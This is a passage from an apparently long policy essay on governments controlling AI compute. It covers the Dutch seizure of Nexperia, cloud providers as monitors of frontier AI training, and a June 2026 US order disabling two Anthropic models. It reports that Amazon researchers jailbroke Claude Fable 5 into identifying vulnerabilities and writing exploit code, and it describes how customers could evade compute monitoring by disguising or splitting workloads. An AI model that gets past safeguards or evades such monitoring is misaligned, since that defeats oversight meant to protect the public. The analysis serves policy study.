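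The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, denied acting for Washington. He wrote in his first letter to parliament on the case, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), that he had issued the order without instructions from any country. He said he acted because Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the Nexperia group. In a second letter, the ministry added that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once the transfers had gone far enough.

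Zhang denies this. He told the court that European executives had mismanaged Nexperia and that he had strengthened production in China to protect it from geopolitical shocks, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Court upholds suspension and orders six month probe into Nexperia*.

American pressure and Zhang's conduct may both have contributed to the order. The court later found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions, without consulting his colleagues. If so, the American threat may have led to the transfers that Karremans wanted to stop, even if nobody in Washington asked him to issue the order.

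### The order and the court case

Karremans issued the order on 30 September 2025 under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the order barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business operations or staff. Karremans called this supervision, not a takeover. He could block decisions that threatened production or know-how, but ordinary production and exports had to continue.

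The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that it invoked the Act "for the first time since 1952", which leaves unclear whether a minister had used it in 1952. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) states that no minister had used the Act since it came into existence.

Zhang lost his post through a different procedure. On 1 October three senior Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the firm. The judges suspended Zhang the same day and confirmed the suspension on 7 October after a hearing. They also appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares, but the administrator votes with them.

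The order and the court case supported each other in practice, although the government describes them as completely separate. They are legally separate, because the order protects the public interest and the court protects the company's. Karremans (2025) told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* that the order worked through the head office's authority over its subsidiaries and needed the board's cooperation. Suspending Zhang made that cooperation more likely, so the state joined the court case and supported the executives' requests.

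Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025. According to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*, the company objected to the state's role and to the judges' first decisions, which they had made in a single day without hearing Wingtech. The complaint about those decisions has some merit, although Wingtech did get a hearing within a week.

### China's export block

China responded on 4 October, before the Dutch public knew about the order. Its commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and distributors from exporting certain components made in China, according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia China vows stability as Dutch freeze sparks global supply concerns* (2025). The finished chips from Dongguan could no longer reach foreign customers without Chinese permission.

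Carmakers suffered quickly because a car needs many of these cheap parts and cannot be finished without them. Manufacturers searched for other supplies, and the Dutch ministry reported that some companies had to stop production, though neither the companies nor their workers had any part in the dispute. China's retaliation against the Dutch decision also put pressure on other European governments.

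Relations inside Nexperia also broke down. The head office stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese plants. Nexperia denied that it had stopped shipping wafers altogether and said it was selling some directly to customers. Those customers then had to find someone to turn the wafers into usable chips.

On 1 November the United States and China announced a trade deal that allowed companies to obtain exemptions from the Chinese export block. The American government also agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year. Chips began to leave China again, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, fifty days after issuing it. He kept only the requirement that Nexperia tell him about transfers of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

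The suspension did not affect the court's measures, although some reports took it to mean that Wingtech had regained control of Nexperia. Calatayud and Kirby (2025) corrected that impression in *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

Karremans told The Guardian that he would do it all again, but he suspended the order less than a week later, as the opposition politician Laurens Dassen pointed out in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Karremans replied to critics that the intervention had exposed an existing weakness, and that Europe would have become more vulnerable if its wafer production had left. This is a fair defence if the plants were about to leave, but it does not show that the government had prepared for the Chinese response. Karremans told parliament that the government had considered various scenarios and their likelihood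 beforehand, and had recognised how sensitive the order would be in relations with China, but in those answers he did not describe a plan for an export block.

### One company becomes two

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* cites a carelessly handled conflict of interest, broken agreements with the economics ministry and limits on the powers of European managers. The court considered these reasons to doubt the company's management but did not make a final finding of mismanagement. It said Karremans's order had played no role in its decision.

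Wingtech replied that the measures had already done irreversible damage, according to Gasgoo's *Wingtech Issues Statement on Nexperia Ruling*. The judges acknowledged that a rift had opened after their first measures and severely disrupted production. They thought Nexperia needed calm and decisive management, but by then its Chinese plants were no longer following instructions from the head office.

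| Part of Nexperia | Location | Who runs it, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head office | Nijmegen | Interim managers and court-appointed officials |
| Wafer plants | Hamburg and Manchester | The Dutch head office |
| Assembly and testing | Malaysia and the Philippines | The Dutch head office |
| Assembly and testing | Dongguan and Wuxi | Local managers and Wingtech |

Each half of the company has been replacing what the other used to supply. The Dutch side is adding assembly capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side has found local manufacturers to make its wafers and expects its three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese side reached mass production in under eleven months. Yicai's interview with the head of the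 Chinese business describes only "risk production" in July and August, which usually means early runs before a manufacturer has fully tested the process.

Karremans wanted to preserve the mutual dependence between European wafer plants and Asian assembly plants. His intervention may have kept the wafer plants in Europe, but the conflict that followed gave both sides a reason to end that dependence.

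The European business has recovered fairly well. Monterie (2026), in *Nexperia herstelt goed ondanks conflict met China*, reports good results from the companies run from Nijmegen. Wingtech has fared much worse. Its revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, to 2.1 billion yuan. It lost 623 million yuan, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier.

Wingtech has taken the dispute to a court in Dongguan. In August 2026 the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations, which is believable because it had already lost control of those subsidiaries. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages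 from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain.

On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one of them, Wingtech had demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued. Fines for disobeying the ruling can reach €300 million, about the value of the assets frozen in China. The court also allowed the officials running Nexperia to look for investors.

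Wingtech says these officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and giving outside investors control of everything else. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny preparing to divide the company or trying to expropriate Wingtech. The officials also argue that export controls would threaten Nexperia's survival if Wingtech regained control.

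Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports the company's warning that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders may be liable in China. A business that works with Nexperia in both countries may therefore risk trouble with one court by obeying the other.

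### Which conditions held

Concentration was the easiest of Hilferding's conditions to meet, since the government had to deal with only one company. Carmakers also had trouble finding other supplies, which showed that they depended on Nexperia's chips, at least in the short run. Karremans's claim that Nexperia was the last producer of basic chips in Europe seems too broad, because Infineon and STMicroelectronics make simple chips there too. But a carmaker sometimes has to test another supplier's part before switching to it.

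Dutch jurisdiction was effective at Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen but not at its plant in Dongguan. The wafer plants were also outside the Netherlands, but they were in Germany and Britain, both friendly countries, and Karremans contacted their governments early to arrange supervision. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) notes a precedent from 2022, when Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. Germany's task was easier because the refineries in which the subsidiaries held stakes were on German soil.

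The failure of jurisdiction weakened Nexperia's command over its main Chinese subsidiary. Nexperia owned all the subsidiary's shares but could not make the managers there obey. In Hilferding's example of a chain of companies, whoever controls company A also controls company B through A's shares in B. This works only if the courts where company B operates will enforce the shareholder's rights. The Chinese managers had their own plants, and the Chinese government opposed the Dutch intervention. A local court later froze the parent's shares.

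Nexperia's plants on the Dutch side, in Europe, Malaysia and the Philippines, kept working. There was no strike like the one at the Russian State Bank, partly because senior managers had themselves asked the court to intervene. But the company could no longer work as a whole without its largest assembly plant.

The Dutch government was independent of Wingtech and acted against its wishes, but it was much less able to ignore China. Hilferding worried about companies controlling their own state, but a company's home government can also put pressure on a foreign state that takes the company over. China's pressure did not get Zhang his job back, because the court kept its measures in place, but the minister did suspend his own order.

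### What this implies for AI chips

A state that seized one part of the AI chip supply chain could face a similar response. Another government could stop its own firms from supplying the seized company or buying from it, and customers in other countries would press for a settlement. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants within four days of the Dutch intervention. A government planning a seizure would first need to secure the foreign stages of production before and after the company's own, by agreement or by stockpiling.

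Retaliation could be weaker or more damaging in the AI chain than it was in the Nexperia case. Nexperia China found replacement wafers within a year, whereas nobody could replace ASML's most advanced machines that quickly. A government that controlled such a supplier would have a stronger bargaining position than the Dutch did, but a prolonged dispute would harm both sides more. Pressure from customers would also build more slowly. A car factory may stop within weeks of running out of a part, while a data centre can keep running on the chips it has and would mainly lose the chance to expand.

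China was defending a Chinese shareholder, so a government that took over a domestic company with mostly domestic shareholders might provoke less retaliation, unless it then cut off foreign buyers. On the other hand, Nexperia's plants all belonged to one group, so the head office had a legal claim to control them. A state that seized TSMC would have no such claim over the South Korean companies that supply memory, even from the start.

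The Dutch order also required only that Nexperia keep producing and leave its factories, knowledge and staff where they were. A government that wanted to decide who received AI chips would have to keep issuing new instructions, and foreign suppliers could refuse any of them.

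## Cloud providers as a point of control

Cloud companies decide every day who gets computing power. A chipmaker loses most of its influence over a chip after selling it, but a cloud provider keeps the chip and sells only access, which it can withdraw. The largest providers are also American, so a single government has authority over them. In both respects they are the closest thing in AI to Hilferding's six Berlin banks.

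### Who owns AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts at around 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 4 million of them in chips that Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

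Epoch AI starts with the number of chips that Nvidia and other makers have sold, then divides them among owners using company accounts and analysts' estimates. The method misses smuggled chips. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, counting them could double the Chinese share. The Chinese share also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, so these shares may have changed since.

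### Concentration by firm and by country

Akimitsu's Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the cloud market is 1,410, below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But the index is based on shares of all cloud revenue, which Akimitsu calls a proxy for installed computing capacity. That revenue includes payments for hosting websites and storing company files, which may need no AI chips. It also excludes computing capacity that companies own and use themselves. Meta owned about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but is missing from the revenue figures because it has no cloud business.

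Epoch AI's ownership shares allow a more direct estimate. Suppose Google has 25 per cent and the other four hyperscalers split the remaining 46 per cent equally, with 11.5 per cent each:

HHI ≥ 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The true index must be higher, because an equal split gives the lowest possible score for the four firms and the sum leaves out the other 29 per cent. It is probably not much higher, since that 29 per cent belongs to many companies.

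All five hyperscalers are American. If we count by country instead of by firm, their combined share contributes 71² = 5,041 to the index, even without smaller American owners or other countries. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among developers of frontier models, with an index of around 490 by firm in 2025 and more than 5,500 by country in 2026.

The firm index matters most to a customer in a dispute with one provider. A score of 1,154 is equivalent to nearly nine equal-sized firms, so a developer that Amazon turns away can try Microsoft or Oracle, much as a German manufacturer could change banks. But the US government could order all five hyperscalers to refuse a developer, which would then have to find its compute in the other 29 per cent. The country index is therefore a better guide to the US government's power, and for governments such as those of France and India it measures dependence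 on another state.

The country index shows where the chips' owners are headquartered, not where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track the chips' location, and American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

### Developers as tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

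| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

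The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock then at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 per cent of it. Smaller developers, people running open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media probably used much of the rest.

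A government that took command of Google would therefore have authority over DeepMind's compute and part of Anthropic's, as well as the chips that run Google's advertising and those that thousands of unrelated businesses rent. It could not simply cut Google's computing power to slow frontier AI without hurting these other users.

But the other users also make it more practical for a government to direct compute. A chip fabricator that wants to make a different product needs a new design and months of production, whereas a cloud provider can reassign a chip to another customer as soon as its contracts allow. If a government wanted more compute for medical research, it could order the hyperscalers to move some from advertising without waiting for new chips. Hilferding's state would have divided the existing output of coal and steel among the other industries in much the same way.

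Cloud providers have less control over customers who use several suppliers. The Berlin banks wanted each firm to deal with a single bank, but frontier developers have been adding providers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave and then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's AI division competes with Anthropic, so a developer with enough money can apparently rent even from a rival.

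A provider can also come to depend on its tenant. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about half a million H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Compute was scarce in 2026 and rental prices were up by about 30 per cent, so Amazon could probably have found another customer for that capacity. In a slump it might not find one, and would then depend on Anthropic as one of Hilferding's banks depended on a firm to which it had lent too much.

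The frontier developers' share of compute seems likely to grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40 per cent in two and a half years. Controlling the large clouds would then come much closer to controlling frontier AI.

### Four roles for a provider

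Governments already make private companies check their customers. Airlines verify passengers' identities, and banks watch for money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers do something similar for frontier AI, in four roles.

A provider would help secure the models on its computers against theft. If a thief copies a model's weights and runs them on another provider's machines, the original provider can no longer control the model. Large providers already have guards, locked buildings and firewalls, which are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers but not hackers working for a state.

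Providers would also keep records of who used how much compute, and when. They already collect most of this information for billing. Officials could use totals to follow the growth of AI and individual records to trace who had trained a model that caused harm.

Besides storing information, the provider would verify who a customer is and whether the customer's account of its work matches what the machines are doing. For example, a developer might say it was training several small models when the pattern of use suggested one very large one.

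Finally, a provider could enforce the rules by cutting off a customer that broke them, or by refusing to start a large training run until the developer had the necessary approval. It could also slow a customer's work while officials investigated.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan compare renting out chips through the cloud with selling them. An exporter can control which country a chip first goes to but has no direct control over resale, while a cloud provider can restrict access by location for as long as the customer is renting.

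Lenin similarly expected to use banks first to learn about firms and then to control them. Heim and colleagues would leave cloud providers in private hands and have them apply public rules, so their plan is closer to German bank supervision after 1934 than to the seizure of the Petrograd banks. It also avoids the problem of keeping seized systems running, because the same engineers would still run the same machines.

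### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several others. They found that providers know a lot about how customers use the hardware but very little about what they use it for.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
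| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Activity across a cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Activity within a machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Already hidden |

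Billing data are enough to estimate the most compute a customer could have used:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of the peak achieved

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A customer who rents 40,000 of them for 90 days and achieves 34 per cent of their peak would perform just over 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues say that reaching it in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s, which seems too high on these assumptions.

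Such a threshold goes out of date quickly. By the same formula, all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Biden's order was meant to cover only models larger than any that existed at the time. If the threshold had stayed in force, it would by now apply to many runs well below the frontier, so Heim and colleagues are right that officials would have to keep revising it.

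The formula gives an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the time among several. A provider can look at the pattern of activity to find out what the customer was doing. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data between them in characteristic ways and sends little to the internet. A model answering the public's questions exchanges much more data with the internet.

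Computer programs can recognise some of these patterns. In one test on records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, classifiers were 95 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten model designs was running. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and hardware than a commercial cloud would have. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Customers could also try to avoid detection by changing the pattern of their work or splitting it among several providers, as money launderers split large payments to stay below the reporting limit.

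A provider normally cannot see whether a developer trained a model on dangerous biological data or ran the safety tests it promised. Some newer chips have a protected area in which a customer could prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest, but this protection also prevents the provider from looking inside on its own. When Heim and colleagues wrote, engineers had not fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

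These blind spots also limit enforcement. A provider can easily close an account, but it cannot single out one model among everything a customer is running unless it can see the code or hosts that model itself. A government that wants to stop particular models, as the American government did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, would often also need the developer's co-operation. By contrast, a director representing one of Hilferding's banks on a company's board could ask what the company was making but would have found it hard to stop production overnight.

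### How customer checks would work

Suppose an unfamiliar company asks to rent 30,000 connected AI chips for three months. Under the process that Heim and colleagues outline, the provider would already have listed which of its hardware could train a frontier model, and these chips would be on the list. Before granting access, the provider would find out who owned the company, if necessary by commissioning an outside investigation, as banks do for risky clients. The company would declare what it wanted the chips for. Once work began, software would compare the activity with that declaration, and staff would follow up any mismatch.

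Very few customers can pay for computing on this scale, so a provider could check each of them carefully. It would have no reason to investigate a student who rents one chip for an afternoon.

The checks are needed because renting restricted chips through the cloud can provide much of the same access as smuggling them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that this came out only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. Amazon already had billing records for either the university or the company that resold it the service.

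The arrangement is much less reliable when the provider and the developer are the same company, or have invested in each other. Google would be checking DeepMind, and Amazon would be checking a developer in which it has a large financial stake. Both sides gain from faster progress, so they have a reason to collude in false reporting. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. These measures would help, but they would require the government inspectors that the plan was meant to make largely unnecessary.

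### The unfinished American rules

The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024, partly to carry out Biden's order. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any that trained a very large model. It did not cover American customers, although their models may be just as dangerous.

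Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a final version of the rule. The department could have kept the identity checks, because they also rested on an order Trump had signed at the end of his first term. In June 2026, Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. This suggests that no general duty to report customers had come into force. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that China was "simply renting what they can't buy".

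A separate bill, the US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would extend export controls to renting chips. The export control law of 2018 gives the government power over goods and technology that leave the country, but a chip in Virginia does not leave the country when someone in Shenzhen uses it. According to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the law does not explicitly address this situation. The bill would let officials control a foreign person's use of American-controlled items over a network much as they control exports.

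The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. A companion bill in the Senate has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. But the last action on the House bill listed in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* came the next day, when the Senate received it and referred it to the Banking Committee. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

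The Commerce Department restricted some renting in its November 2026 rule without waiting for the Act. The Act would still matter because a company challenging such a rule in court could argue that the 2018 law gave the department no authority over remote use.

### Ways round the large providers

Developers can buy their own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in doing so, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google-designed chips in 2026. Rules for cloud providers could also cover developers' own data centres, as Heim and colleagues recommend, and a site with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide. But the developer would then be reporting on itself, and a government could no longer stop its work by ordering a cloud provider to cut off access.

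Developers could also get compute from smaller providers. If the hyperscalers have 71 per cent of AI compute and Chinese companies about 5, the remaining 24 per cent comes to nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Much of it belongs to firms such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, which an American law could easily cover. The rest is less useful to a frontier developer than the total suggests, because large training runs generally need many chips in one place.

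A state could also attract AI developers by promising light oversight. Heim and colleagues compare this with Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. They suggest selling advanced chips only to countries that agree to supervise their cloud providers. Compute is easier to police than company profits in this respect, because a state offering light oversight would need chips from the governments it was trying to undercut.

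### American data centres abroad

A hyperscaler's foreign data centres are subject to two governments. The United States can give orders to the parent company, but the host country controls the building, the electricity and the local staff. The managers of Nexperia's plant in Dongguan stopped obeying the company's Dutch head office. An American data centre in a friendly country is less likely to break away, partly because its software and spare parts come from the parent. But the host government could still forbid it to hand over records or cut off local customers.

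On 20 November 2026 Trump said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", because otherwise "China will take all of them". Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he had not yet told his own officials about the plan and gave no details of how he would enforce it. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that he mentioned a planned data centre in Finland that his administration would not allow. Hale (2026), in *We're going to keep it all in this country*, called the plan a ban, but Trump also said that companies could still build abroad if they paid. No order or bill appears to have followed so far.

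Such a tax would strengthen American jurisdiction over compute, since no foreign government could then inspect or seize the machines. It might also slow construction. Many American communities have turned against data centres, and anger about them and electricity prices helped Democrats in the midterm elections. The day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but a power line still takes years to build.

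The tax probably would not keep compute away from China. An American company that owns a data centre in Finland must still obey American export rules. If the company does not build there, Finnish customers might rent compute from the United States or look for a supplier outside American control. The second outcome would leave the United States with less leverage than it has now.

### Privacy and dependence

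Monitoring compute does not require reading anyone's data, but a government may ask for more once the system exists. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in a Harvard law journal, Lu (2025) compares the issue to the long dispute over encryption "backdoors", which would give officials access to protected messages. Lu argues that forcing providers to decrypt customer data, or to build the means to do so, raises problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the First, which protects speech.

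Heim and colleagues also reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data. They would rely on billing records and technical measurements from a small number of corporations, which have weaker privacy claims than individuals. This seems a good answer for training runs but is less convincing for models already in use, because the customer's data then include the public's conversations with the model. A rule against a particular kind of misuse would be hard to enforce without reading some of those conversations. The 2024 proposal shows how easily the scope can widen, since its identity checks applied to every foreign cloud customer, including those with no interest in AI.

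Foreign governments also object that the supervisor would be American. If a French hospital or an Indian start-up rented compute from Microsoft, its use would be recorded under rules in which its own government had no say. In 2022, American authorities used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

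Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments, which would then share some of the information with Washington. This would answer part of the privacy complaint, but an American president could still order the provider to cut the customer off, or tax the provider for building a data centre in the customer's country.

Britain, India and Japan have all looked at ways to build more of their own computing capacity. National data centres would protect them if an American cloud provider stopped serving them, and would give their regulators direct access to the machines. But they would still need advanced chips, and would have to buy most of them from American companies under American export rules.

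## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

A government can also stop an AI model without touching the chips or data centres behind it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about its two newest models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. The department relied on export law from 2018 and needed no new legislation from Congress. It withdrew the order 18 days later.

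### One model in two versions

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of organisations for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than any other model. Attackers would want the same ability, so Anthropic equipped Fable with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. These classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

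Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, reported a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) for Fable. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak.

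### The afternoon of 12 June

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) cites a source who said officials first called at 1 p.m., demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Fortune (2026) reports that other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking. Both accounts may be true, since officials and the company could disagree about whether four hours of calls was fair warning.

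The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

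### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, the instrument BIS had used against Nvidia's chips in 2022 and 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is an export regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

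BIS normally uses these letters to restrict sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world. The military-intelligence regulation names a short list of countries and was not written for places like Britain and Canada.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the server. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an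 export. The Remote Access Security Act rests on the same view of existing law.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to many questions. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the regulations are less strict about a similar risk. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

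Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would be a reason to block those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

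Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. A legally doubtful power can still be very effective when a company has only hours to decide whether to obey and its managers could be prosecuted if they guess wrong.

### Customers who came through the cloud

Many businesses used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud instead of buying it directly from Anthropic. The Commerce Department wrote only to Anthropic, which then had to get the cloud companies to act. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a status notice in which Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Smaller resellers also suspended access. Vercel said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*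 that it did not know whether the model would return.

Some businesses may not have known they were using Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that sent requests to the model in the background. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. They usually had no claim under their contracts. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that these contracts typically offer credits for a short outage and may let the customer leave after a long one, and that the 18-day suspension fell between the two.

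### The terms of the withdrawal

The government restored access in stages:

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small group of approved partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | The same organisations, with talks about adding others |

The letter of 26 June also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

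On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's lawyers list three commitments from Anthropic that he recorded in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define what would count as a breach or promise Anthropic a hearing before any new order.

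Anthropic wrote on its own page that it had trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff for joint research and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. Anthropic had worked with officials for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But promising compute for the government's own work is a small step from denial towards direction, and Anthropic did so while officials still controlled when Fable could return.

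### How serious the flaw was

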